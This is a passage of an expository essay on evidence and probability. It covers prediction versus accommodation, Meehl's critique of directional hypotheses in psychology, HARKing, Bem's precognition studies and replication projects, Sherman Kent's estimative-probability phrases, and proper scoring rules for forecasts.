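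The statement was a risky prediction when he made it without knowing the DNA result. Before that result, it counted against him, because a liar had a 5% chance of naming a Samoan and an honest witness had only a 1% chance of having seen one. The probability of guilt at that point is 99% in the network.

The labels "old evidence" and "new evidence" don't help much here, because they depend only on whether the defendant's statement or the DNA report came first. What matters is whether the defendant knew the result when he spoke. A defendant who spoke a week after the consultant finished, but had heard nothing of the result, still belongs in the first column.

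### How far the numbers can be trusted

With these figures, the odds of guilt are about 17 times higher if the defendant read the report before speaking. That factor does not depend on the first four items. A juror who thinks silence is no evidence of guilt would put the probability of guilt at about 17% if the defendant spoke before reading the report and 78% if he spoke after, and the corresponding odds also differ by a factor of about 17.

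The factor depends heavily on the guess that 5% of liars would have thought of a Samoan unprompted. With the 1% that Mortera and Thompson considered, the probability of guilt for the uninformed defendant falls from 38% to 11%. With 25%, it rises to 76%. Nobody has measured how often guilty defendants in Long Beach falsely blame a Samoan, so the 38% is best read as an illustration.

The final figures also depend on what is assumed about the unidentified DNA. If the defendant was guilty, the DNA might have come from any local resident, including the 1% who are Pacific Islanders. On that assumption, the DNA by itself would favour neither side, and the two figures would be about 71% and 98%. The order would matter as much as before, but the uninformed defendant would no longer seem likely to be innocent.

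The ratio of 302 has a firmer basis because it comes from measured frequencies of genetic variants, but it is easy to miscalculate. The profile covers six places in the genome, and multiplying a separate ratio for each gives only 163. That method is wrong because it allows a non-Samoan donor to belong to a different group at each place. One variant in the profile is fairly common among African Americans and another among Hispanics, but the donor had to belong to the same group throughout. Using 163 would raise the uninformed defendant's probability of guilt from 38% to 54%.

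The order in which a story and a fact emerge therefore matters when it changes the probability that someone would have told the story if it were false. The change can be small. About 36% of Long Beach's residents were Hispanic at the time, so if the DNA had pointed to a Hispanic man, a liar who hadn't read the report might still have named a Hispanic man more than a third of the time. Reading the report could then have raised that probability less than threefold.

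It also matters who tells the story. Suppose the defendant had said nothing and his lawyer, who was not in the park, had guessed that the killer was Samoan. His guess would not be evidence about the murder, whether it came before or after the report, and only the DNA would count. The defendant's words can be evidence because he may have seen the killer.

### The theorist as an archer

A scientific theorist has seldom witnessed anything in that sense, so philosophers who think order matters in science need another reason to care what the theorist knew. Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, first rejects the popular reason that only a prediction really tests a theory. He imagines his two sons shooting arrows at barns. One hits a target that was already there, and the other shoots first and then paints a target around his arrow. The first boy is obviously the better archer, but Lipton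 argues that drawing the popular conclusion from this confuses the theory with the theorist, since different data would still have refuted the theory that the theorist actually built. Howson and Mayo made much the same reply to Giere.

Lipton's own argument starts from a conflict between two aims, since scientists want a theory to be simple but also to cover varied facts. Theorists who already know an awkward fact may complicate the theory to capture it, perhaps without noticing, which Lipton calls *fudging*. If they don't know the result, they can't tell which complication would help, so they have no reason to add one. Lipton compares this to a drug trial in which the doctor doesn't know which patients received the drug, so hopes for the drug can't affect the doctor's judgement.

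The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from chemistry. Chemists once thought that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston, but some substances turned out to gain weight when they burned. Defenders of the theory made it fit by proposing that phlogiston had negative weight, a property that nothing else was known to have.

Lipton's second, simpler argument is that scientists must accommodate whatever data exist, but they can choose which predictions to test, and they will tend to choose those that would most strongly support their theory. This explains why predictions as a group may be better evidence than accommodations, but it doesn't show that a particular fact would have counted for more if someone had predicted it.

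In 2003 the philosopher Roger White compared the theorist to an archer who may or may not be good at hitting the truth. A theory may fit a fact because the theorist designed it to fit, or because the theorist has a way of choosing theories that tends to lead to true ones. As in Maher's coin-tossing example, the fit is evidence of good aim only if we can rule out design. In the murder trial, design corresponds to the defendant having read the report, and good aim to his having seen the killer.

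### The reader who needs no biography

Both arguments face the objection that someone who can inspect the theory does not need to know anything about its author. A chemist can see that negative weight is an odd property without asking who proposed it or when. Worrall takes this side in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*. He denies that the time order of theory and evidence matters in itself, and argues that Maher's coin-tossing example does not show that it matters in any scientifically significant way.

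Lipton answers that scientists are imperfect judges of their own theories. A theorist may sincerely think a complication fits naturally when colleagues can see that it does not.

White claims that some advantage remains even for a reader who has all the scientific community's evidence and background knowledge. Such a reader still can't be sure that the community's instruments and standards of judgement are reliable, and a successful prediction is evidence that they are. That seems right, but the prediction is then evidence about methods that many theories share. It can raise confidence in a theory whose support was in doubt, but it will add little where the methods already have a long record of success.

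The strength of the objection depends on how much there is to inspect. Anyone can see the adjustable exponent in Newcomb's law of gravity without reading his letters, but the words "a huge Samoan guy" don't show whether the defendant had read a DNA report.

In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts a theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts that the evidence will turn up. Most people would call this dishonest. Anyone who thinks order never matters has to say that the scientist lied only about something incidental. A defendant who hid that he had read the report would be telling a similar lie, and the lie could move a jury that accepted Mortera and Thompson's figures from 91% to 38%.

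### Evidence made to fit the story

Knowing the theory first can also weaken the evidence. Mortera and Thompson give the example of a forensic scientist who compares marks from a crime scene after learning that an eyewitness has identified the defendant. If that knowledge makes the scientist more willing to report a match, the match partly reflects the eyewitness's opinion, and the two together are weaker evidence than two independent findings. Not telling the scientist about the identification would prevent this.

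Dellsén, who argues that accommodated data are less open to manipulation, gives examples from physics. Jan Hendrik Schön invented the results of several semiconductor experiments, and others caught him because different sets of his data contained identical random noise. René Blondlot probably deceived himself when he announced a new radiation in 1903, N-rays, which supposedly made an electric spark slightly brighter. More than 40 other French scientists reported seeing the effect, though N-rays do not exist. If observers who expect a brighter spark will report one whether or not N-rays exist, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even forty reports are no evidence for N-rays.

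A close match between prediction and data can also be suspicious when the theory is correct. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance predicted three yellow peas for every green one in the second generation, and he reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. A single result that close could easily be luck, but the statistician R. A. Fisher analysed Mendel's experiments in 1936 and concluded that someone, perhaps an assistant, had falsified most of the data to match Mendel's predictions.

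Dellsén shows how such doubts affect the theory's probability. If we aren't sure that reported data are accurate, we should average the theory's probability if they are accurate and its probability if they aren't, weighted by how much we trust the data. Suppose those probabilities are 80% and 20%. If we are 95% sure of accommodated data, the theory's probability is 77%. If we are only 85% sure of predicted data, because the experimenter knew what to hope for, it is 71%.

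The advantage disappears for people who gathered the data themselves, and largely disappears when others can easily check the result. Otherwise, Dellsén thinks some doubt about the data is usually reasonable. A 2009 review of surveys found that about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating or altering data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had. He accepts that prediction has advantages too, and concludes that in most cases both kinds are present, with no obvious way to tell which is larger.

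But accommodated data can mislead without fraud. Mortera and Thompson imagine researchers who search a health survey for interesting patterns and find that people who eat kumquats have better digestion. Suppose a planned test of kumquats would give a false positive 5% of the time. If the researchers instead looked at 50 foods that had no effect, and the results were independent, they would have a 92% chance of getting at least one false positive. The search makes a false claim very likely to appear, so it affects the kumquat theory much as the report affected the defendant's story.

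Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, finds no general reason to prefer prediction to accommodation. He accepts that fudging and overfitting are real problems for accommodation, but argues that prediction has comparable problems, and that having more accommodated evidence can often outweigh any advantage prediction does have. In the trial, for example, if a camera had recorded a third man leaving the park with a knife, the recording would help the defendant a great deal, even if he had watched it before giving his account.

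Syrjänen also doubts that a striking prediction shows a theory to be true. When many scientists compete over a long period to produce successful theories, some will succeed by luck, as a few of a thousand people guessing coin tosses would. He would rather judge a theory by its consequences, including how specific they are and how much they cover, than by what its author knew. That is usually the better test for a theory set out in full, but it would not have helped the jury in Long Beach, who had to decide whether to believe a man who might have read the answer beforehand.

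## Psychology experiments: predicting only a direction

Many theories in psychology predict only the direction of a difference. A theory of anxiety, for example, may predict that anxious people will remember fewer words from a list than calm people, but not how many fewer. Psychologists usually test such a prediction by comparing two groups and checking whether they differ in that direction by more than chance would easily explain.

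### Rejecting "no difference"

The American psychologist Paul Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, illustrates the procedure by asking whether girls are brighter than boys. Suppose that 100 girls average 5 points more than 100 boys on an intelligence test. The gap might be an accident, since two samples rarely have exactly the same average. The researcher starts from the *null hypothesis*, that girls and boys in general do not differ, and calculates how often a gap of at least 5 points would arise if that were true. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15, it would arise about 2% of the time. By convention, a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time is *statistically significant*, so the researcher rejects the null hypothesis.

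The 2% is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting the null hypothesis also doesn't show that a particular theory is right, because a theory normally claims much more than that two groups differ. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), Meehl contrasts psychology with farming. If plots treated with potash yield more corn than untreated plots, almost the only conclusion to draw is that potash helps corn grow. But a difference between anxious and calm people could have many explanations, including what Meehl calls "my grandmother's common sense".

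### Meehl's paradox

Meehl's main complaint is that the null hypothesis is almost always false, whether or not the theory is true. He gives the example of two seemingly unrelated variables, how quickly schoolchildren can name colours and which religion their fathers prefer. Religion is correlated with social class, which is correlated with vocabulary and eagerness to please a teacher. For the children of two denominations to have the same average speed, all these influences would have to be equal or cancel out exactly.

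Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors. They paired 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, choice of college and interest in woodworking, and found statistically significant relationships in 91% of the pairs. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl mentions a relationship between boys' preferred shop courses and their Lutheran synod. He called this background of small, real correlations the *crud factor*.

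If someone pairs a psychological theory with an experiment at random, they can declare, for no reason, that the theory predicts a higher score in the first group. There is almost certainly a real difference between the groups, and half the time it will be in the declared direction. A large enough study will detect it, so predictions from a worthless theory will succeed about half the time. Meehl compares such a success to correctly forecasting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

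In a study large enough to detect any difference, a worthless theory has a ½ chance of predicting the direction correctly. A true theory's chance is at most 1, so a correct prediction gives a likelihood ratio of at most 2 to 1 in favor of the true theory.

Physicists usually make point predictions, so a more accurate measurement makes their tests harder to pass. To compare this with predicting only a direction, suppose that the real difference between two groups is 0.2 standard deviations if a theory is true, and is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5 if the theory is worthless. One psychologist predicts only a positive difference and succeeds if the result is positive and statistically significant. Another predicts 0.2 and succeeds if the result is within a range around 0.2 that a correct prediction would pass 95% of the time.

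| People in each group | Direction only: success if theory is worthless | Likelihood ratio for a success | Exactly 0.2: success if theory is worthless | Likelihood ratio for a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 1.2 | 64% | 1.5 |
| 500 | 38% | 2.4 | 25% | 3.8 |
| 5,000 | 46% | 2.2 | 8% | 12 |
| 50,000 | 49% | 2.1 | 2.5% | 38 |

The directional ratio rises slightly above 2 in the middle of the table because a study with 500 people in each group misses some of the accidental differences. It then falls back towards 2. With 50,000 people in each group, the researcher knows the difference to within about 0.01 standard deviations, but that accuracy doesn't strengthen the evidence for a theory that predicts only "more than zero".

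Meehl conceded that his argument was less convincing for true experiments, where researchers randomly assign people to groups. Random assignment removes systematic differences in class or religion, leaving only the effects of the treatment. He still expected these effects to rarely be zero, since almost anything that happens to people slightly affects their attention or mood. One of his examples is that squeezing a hand-grip slightly improves people's performance on an unrelated mental task.

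If these side effects are only 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, a study with 500 people in each group will rarely detect them, and a success favours the true theory by about 29 to 1. With 50,000 people in each group, the same success favours it by only 2.3 to 1. So a directional prediction can be good evidence in a moderately sized experiment, as long as the side effects are much smaller than the effect the theory implies.

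### Seven successes and three failures

A failed directional prediction should count for more than a successful one. If the theory is true, a large study should almost never find a clear difference in the wrong direction, whereas if the theory is worthless, the study will find such a difference half the time. Meehl complained that psychologists reviewing the research on a theory ignored this and just counted results, so that a theory with seven successes and three failures seemed well supported.

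Suppose that the theory, if true, would give the right direction 90% of the time, with the remaining 10% allowing for badly run studies. If all ten studies are large and independent, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^7\times\left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^3\approx 0.49$$

or about 2 to 1 *against* the theory.

When a prediction fails, researchers seldom conclude that the theory is wrong, because they can usually blame an auxiliary assumption. Meehl imagines a psychologist who wants to know how social fear affects vision. To frighten shy young men, the psychologist hires a beautiful assistant, has her wear Chanel No. 5 and tells her to be both seductive and hostile. If the men see as well as before, the theory may be wrong, but perhaps they were not shy, or not frightened, or the assistant forgot her instructions. Astronomers faced the same difficulty with Uranus, but they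 could check their auxiliary assumptions more easily.

Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, lists ten complications in testing psychological theories. Some make good theories look bad and others make bad theories look good, usually by unknown amounts. He limits the criticism to explanatory theories tested with correlations and directional predictions, in fields such as personality and social psychology, and excludes practical questions such as whether a test score predicts suicide.

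Meehl thought that theories in these fields were seldom established or refuted, and that psychologists just lost interest in them. In the 1960s, for example, psychologists published many papers on why groups make riskier decisions than individuals. Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 of them in 1973 and concluded that nobody yet knew whether this was true of real groups.

A theory can gain stronger support by making several directional predictions, as Lykken suggested in 1968. Ten successes out of ten would be up to 1,024 times as likely if the theory were true as if it were worthless. But that figure assumes that the ten predictions are independent, and the crud factor makes this doubtful. If richer children do better on all ten tests, a theory that happens to predict higher scores for the richer group will be right every time because of that one difference between the groups.

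### Rain in April

Meehl's remedy was to predict numbers, or at least narrow ranges. He illustrated it with an imaginary weather theory. If the theory predicts that it will rain sometime in April, nobody will be impressed when it does. Predicting more rain in April than in May is hardly better, even if the difference is statistically significant. If the theory predicts rain on seven days and it rains on seven, people may take notice but suspect luck. If it names the seven days correctly, they should take it seriously, since there are about two million ways to choose seven days out of 30. Correctly predicting the amount of rain on each day would be even more impressive.

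A theory that cannot predict numbers may still predict more than a direction, such as the order in which several groups will score or the shape of a curve. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, so the evidence can favor a theory that correctly predicts the whole order by 120 to 1 over one that picks an order at random. Meehl also recommended estimating the same quantity in several ways. Chemists have about a dozen methods of estimating the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, and the rough agreement among the estimates is strong evidence that molecules exist in that number.

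He tried this approach in his own research on schizophrenia, using equations to estimate how many people in a mixed group belong to a hidden type. The equations also imply relationships among the estimates that a researcher can check. He and Robert Golden tested the method on 600 computer-generated samples whose true composition they knew. In 228 samples, at least one estimate was badly off. The checks flagged all 228, along with 36 samples in which no estimate was badly off.

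Meehl later proposed an index for grading predictions, which Ladislas Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, sets out as

$$\left(1-\frac{\text{error}}{\text{plausible range}}\right)\times\left(1-\frac{\text{width of prediction}}{\text{plausible range}}\right)$$

The error is the distance from the result to the nearest value the theory allowed. Suppose a correlation could lie anywhere from −1 to 1 and turns out to be 0.4. A theory that predicted only a positive correlation has no error, but its prediction covered half the range, so it scores 0.5. A theory that predicted 0.1 to 0.3 was wrong by 0.1, a twentieth of the range, but its prediction covered only a tenth of the range, so it scores 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Meehl wanted near misses to earn credit because he thought all theories in psychology were at best approximately true.

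The index gives too much of this credit. A theory that predicted exactly 0.2 would score 0.65 if the correlation turned out to be 0.9, which is higher than the score of the vague theory that was right. Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, tested the index in simulations and found that precision affected the score far more than accuracy did, and that sample size hardly affected the average score. A likelihood ratio avoids both faults, as the thermometer example showed.

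### Can psychology supply the numbers?

Meehl doubted that his remedy would work everywhere. In 1967 he thought it unrealistic to demand numerical theories from psychologists who were not ready to build them, and in 1978 he wondered whether personality and social psychology would ever have an impressive theory. But in notes for a 2003 talk, he still urged psychologists to invent theories that predict points or narrow intervals.

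In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that he had missed the main point of the 1967 paper for years. Physicists, he explains, test the model they care about, and with enough data they can reject circular orbits and replace them with ellipses. Psychologists test a null hypothesis that nobody believes, so rejecting it teaches them little.

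Gelman thinks psychologists should respond by building the best model they can, knowing it is imperfect, and improving it as data accumulate. He does not think they should build models like those of physics, because too much goes on in a person's head. His approach gives up the hope of one decisive test but keeps what mattered in Meehl's argument, because the researcher estimates the size of an effect and looks for where the model is wrong.

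One commenter on Gelman's post objected that a directional prediction can still face a strong test when the opposite direction is a serious possibility. This is correct, and it limits the 2-to-1 rule, which compares a theory with pure guesswork. If the observed direction has only a 5% chance under a rival theory, the result can favour the successful theory over that rival by up to 20 to 1. Psychologists can therefore learn a good deal from a directional prediction when two reasonable theories disagree about the direction.

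### Twenty comparisons

So far we have assumed that the researcher chose the prediction before seeing the data. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term *HARKing*, for "hypothesizing after the results are known", to describe presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as if it had come before them.

Suppose that a researcher compares first-born and later-born people on 20 traits, none of which is really related to birth order. By the same calculation as for the 50 foods in the kumquat example, the chance of at least one false finding is

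$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

The researcher finds that first-borns are more punctual. The published paper begins with a theory of family roles, derives that first-borns should be punctual, and reports a successful test. A reader who believes this will think the theory had only a 2.5% chance of passing by luck (half of 5%, because only one direction would have counted). But if the researcher could have fitted the theory to a difference in any of the 20 traits, in either direction, the chance of an apparent success by luck was 64%. The result then favours the theory by at most 1.6 to 1.

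The psychologist Mark Rubin defends hypotheses formed after the fact. In *The Costs of HARKing* (2022), he argues that some of the harms Kerr listed are misconceived and that others come from different practices. He says readers can judge whether earlier theory and evidence support a hypothesis, regardless of when its author thought of it. He also thinks it is too early to blame HARKing for the failure of many findings to replicate.

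Rubin seems right that deriving a prediction after the result is known does no harm by itself. If an established theory already implied that first-borns are punctual and nobody had noticed, the finding could support that theory, as Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's. The harm in the birth-order example comes from hiding the other 19 comparisons. Rubin would attribute that harm to selective reporting, but selective reporting is very hard to detect when a paper is written as if punctuality had been the question from the start.

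### Nine experiments on precognition

In 2011 a leading journal of social psychology published *Feeling the Future*, in which Daryl Bem of Cornell University reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total, on whether people can sense future events. Bem mostly reversed the order of events in familiar experiments. In one, students tried to recall a list of words, then practised some that a computer had picked at random. They recalled more of the words they would later practise than of the others. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

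In the first experiment, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a computer screen hid a picture. The computer chose the position only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, the students were right on 53.1% of 1,560 guesses. With other pictures, they did no better than chance.

Meehl's crud factor cannot explain this, because a properly random choice of curtain has no connection with social class or anything else about the students. Here the null hypothesis of exactly 50% was entirely believable. The result favours a rate of 53.1% over 50% by about 20 to 1, but nobody had predicted 53.1%. If precognition could have produced any rate from 50% to 100%, all equally probable, averaging the likelihood over that range favours precognition over guessing by only about 1.3 to 1. A narrower range of 50% to 60% raises this to about 6 to 1, still far too little to persuade anyone who thinks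 precognition extremely improbable.

Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and other critics argued in 2011 that Bem had explored his data and then reported the results as if they were tests of predictions. He had tried several kinds of picture, and with five kinds there is a 23% chance that at least one gives a false positive. Bem's paper presents the effect of erotic pictures as the main hypothesis, but he had not publicly registered it, so readers could not check whether he had chosen it before seeing the data. He had also once advised students, in a guide to writing journal articles, to write the article that made most sense after seeing the results rather than the one they had planned.

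Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French repeated the word-practice experiment three times and found no effect. Jeff Galak and colleagues ran seven versions of Bem's two word experiments with 3,289 people and found an average effect close to zero. Bem and three colleagues replied in 2015 by combining 90 experiments from 33 laboratories, and found a small effect in favour of precognition. But combining experiments cannot correct for selective reporting within them, and most of the 90 had no registered plan.

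Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues then repeated the curtain experiment using a method that believers and sceptics had agreed on beforehand. Ten laboratories took part, and the computers sent each guess straight to a public record. In 2023 the team reported that 2,115 people had made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures and were right 49.89% of the time. If the guesses were independent, this result favours a rate of 50% over Bem's 53.1% by more than 10<sup>33</sup> to 1, and over 50.5% by about 15 to 1.

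### Predictions registered in advance

Bem's experiments helped persuade psychologists to change how they worked. Many now *preregister* a study by filing a dated plan of its hypotheses and analyses before they collect the data. Some journals go further by offering *registered reports*. Reviewers judge the question and the method, and the journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the result.

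Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

It's hard to see how honest and complete reporting could produce a 96% rate of positive results. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need a 96% chance of detecting the effect, and Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology studies are notorious for a low chance of detecting real effects. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (Haeffel, 2022) calls the record "an extraordinary winning streak". A rate of 44% is what we would expect if about half the hypotheses were true and each study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

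Scheel and colleagues think registered reports reduce two kinds of bias: leaving negative results unpublished, and analysing data in ways that raise the rate of false positives. But the two groups of papers may also have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt a claim, and 41 of the 71 registered reports were replications of earlier studies. That explains only a small part of the gap, because only half of the other 30 had positive results. Even for new studies, researchers may reserve the format for riskier ideas. Nobody assigned hypotheses to the two formats at random, so the gap of 52 percentage points does not measure the bias alone.

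Registration shows readers how many comparisons the researcher planned, so they can see if a paper reports only one of 20. It does not make a prediction more precise, so a registered prediction that one group will score higher is still subject to Meehl's paradox.

Researchers may also say they registered a prediction when they didn't. Four laboratories spent six years looking for new effects in social psychology and trying to replicate them. UC Santa Barbara announced that they had replicated 16 new findings using preregistration, large samples and careful repetition of the original methods. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) presented this as evidence that good methods work. Several of its 17 authors were prominent campaigners for preregistration.

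The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer had pointed out that the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind the title's claim, although the paper said they had. The retraction notice also says that the paper misstated what the study was designed to test, and that the authors chose measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". According to the critics, the project was originally meant to study whether effects shrink when researchers repeat an experiment.

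Jessica Hullman reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), she reports that the paper sometimes counted the pilot studies as the original discoveries and sometimes the later confirmatory studies, and that she could find preregistrations for only a handful of the pilots. The critics also objected that the design couldn't show that the methods produced the high success rate. The retraction removes one piece of evidence that preregistration and similar practices make findings more replicable, but it doesn't show that the 16 effects are false or that preregistration fails.

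### Repeating published studies

The newest large projects suggest that about half of published findings replicate. Felix Holzmeister and colleagues repeated 26 online experiments from one leading journal and reported in 2025 that 54% gave a significant result in the original direction. The effects averaged 45% of their original size.

A much larger project, SCORE, reported its results in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). Its researchers repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to psychology. Most of the new studies had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The team found a significant result in the original direction for 49% of the papers. For the 58 psychology papers, the figure was between 42.5% and 49%. The biologist Tim Parker, who was not involved, told The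 New York Times (2026) that the low rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

Meehl argued that a large study can confirm a worthless directional claim half the time, so some of these successes may have been luck. We can use the failures to estimate roughly how many. For about 10% of the papers, the replication found a significant effect in the *opposite* direction. If accidental effects are equally likely to go either way, about another 10% probably agreed with the original paper by accident. That would leave about 40% with a direction that was right for some better reason.

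The original papers do much worse if we treat their measured effects as point predictions. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was expected, because the team repeated only positive results, and a study that overestimates an effect is more likely to get a positive result. But the original figure lay within the replication's margin of error for only 29% of the papers.

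## Forecasts in words and in numbers

A psychologist who predicts that one group will score higher has at least said which result would count against the theory. Political forecasters often leave even that unclear by saying only that something "may well" happen or is "a real possibility". In 1951 the American intelligence official Sherman Kent found that even people who had agreed to use such a phrase could mean quite different things by it.

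### A serious possibility

Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the forecasts that US intelligence agencies prepared jointly for the government. In March 1951 the agencies concluded that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, as Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds.

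Kent then asked the other Board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had worked on the sentence together and approved it without noticing that they disagreed about the forecast.

In a survey that the CIA published alongside Kent's article, analysts most often took "serious possibility" to mean 60%, and policy officials 70%. Only about half of each group came within ten percentage points of its most common answer. Such misunderstandings can be harmful. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

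Nobody invaded Yugoslavia in 1951. A defender of the estimate could say that the agencies had only called an attack possible. If tanks had crossed the border, the same person could have said that the agencies had given fair warning. Both defences work because the phrase gave no probability for an attack, so we can't calculate a likelihood for the estimate and compare it with a rival's.

Unlike the published sentence, the Board members' private odds gave the outcome a definite likelihood. The member at 20% had given an 80% chance to what happened, Kent had given it 35%, and the member at 80% had given it 20%. The quiet year was therefore evidence for the most relaxed member's view over the most worried member's by 4 to 1.

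Kent suspected that writers partly wanted this protection. They looked for an expression that seemed definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility". He and a colleague, Max Foster, proposed fixing the meaning of a few phrases instead. They first tried eleven, decided that such fine distinctions were unjustified, and settled on five:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
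| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds they could not estimate at all. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that he was giving language a "bogus precision", and he never got the agencies to adopt the table. Kent himself noticed that calling a 30% chance "improbable" makes it sound smaller than it is. The table also has no phrase for a 15% chance.

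### Grading a forecast

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a criterion for what counts as the event, and a probability. The Yugoslav estimate had a date, the end of 1951, but no probability. Without a date, a forecast of an attack could never be proved wrong, because the attack might still come. The estimate's criterion was less clear, since people could have argued over whether a border raid was an "attack".

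A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a stated probability by what then happened. One of the best known comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Glenn Brier worried that forecasters would play the system, choosing forecasts that scored well over forecasts they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to remove that temptation. For a yes-or-no question, the *Brier score* is now usually given as

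$$(q-x)^2$$

where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. (Brier's own version also counted the error on "no", which doubles every score.)

Friedman and colleagues give the example of someone who forecasts a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2018. The score is 0.4², or 0.16, if he loses it and 0.6², or 0.36, if he stays. Assad was still president when 2018 ended, so the forecast scores 0.36.

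The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. The Assad forecast gave a 40% chance that he would stay, so its score is −0.92 using natural logarithms.

Suppose the forecaster really believed that the chance was 60%, but considered stating some other figure, *q*. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected Brier score is

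$$0.6(1-q)^2+0.4q^2=0.24+(q-0.6)^2$$

which is lowest when *q* is 0.6. The table compares this with the logarithmic score and with a simpler rule that penalises the plain error, without squaring it.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected plain error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
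| 60% | 0.240 | −0.673 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.280 | −0.778 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.363 | −1.229 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.400 | minus infinity | 0.40 |

Under the plain-error rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance does best by claiming to be certain it will happen. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, the best answer is 60%. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *strictly proper* if forecasters can get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. The incentive to do so assumes that forecasters care about their average score. If only first place wins a prize, they may again be tempted to exaggerate, because in a large field the winner may be someone who exaggerated and got lucky.

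The logarithmic score connects forecasting to the rest of the theory of evidence. If two forecasters gave the actual outcome probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the difference between their scores is

$$\log p_1-\log p_2=\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The most relaxed Board member beats the most worried one by log 0.8 − log 0.2, which is log 4, and the likelihood ratio was 4 to 1. Over a series of forecasts, adding up the differences gives the same answer as multiplying the ratios, as with the coloured light. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is a *bit*, and a lead of one bit means a ratio of 2 to 1.

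A difference in Brier scores doesn't give the likelihood ratio between two forecasts. If one forecaster gives an event a 99% chance, another gives it 99.9%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. But the first forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of 1% and the second gave it 0.1%, so the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in favor of the first.

A single wrong forecast of 100% earns a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Friedman and colleagues mainly used the Brier score for this reason, since 19% of the forecasts in their data were exactly 0% or 100%. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

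### Always saying 30%

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can easily achieve it without knowing anything about tomorrow.

Brier gives ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095, less than half as much, because they gave high probabilities when it rained and low ones when it did not. *Sharpness* is the tendency to give probabilities near 0% or 100%.

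Sharp but poorly calibrated forecasts can score worse than simply repeating the base rate. Someone who said each time that it was certain to stay dry would have been right on seven of the ten occasions but scored 0.30, which is worse than the score for always giving a 30% chance of rain.

When two forecasters are equally well calibrated, the same observations can favor the sharper one strongly. Suppose it rains on 12 of 40 days. The first forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. The second gives 90% on ten days, nine of which turn out wet, and 10% on the other thirty, three of which turn out wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second forecaster's probabilities made the actual sequence of wet and dry days about 92,000 times as probable as the first forecaster's did.

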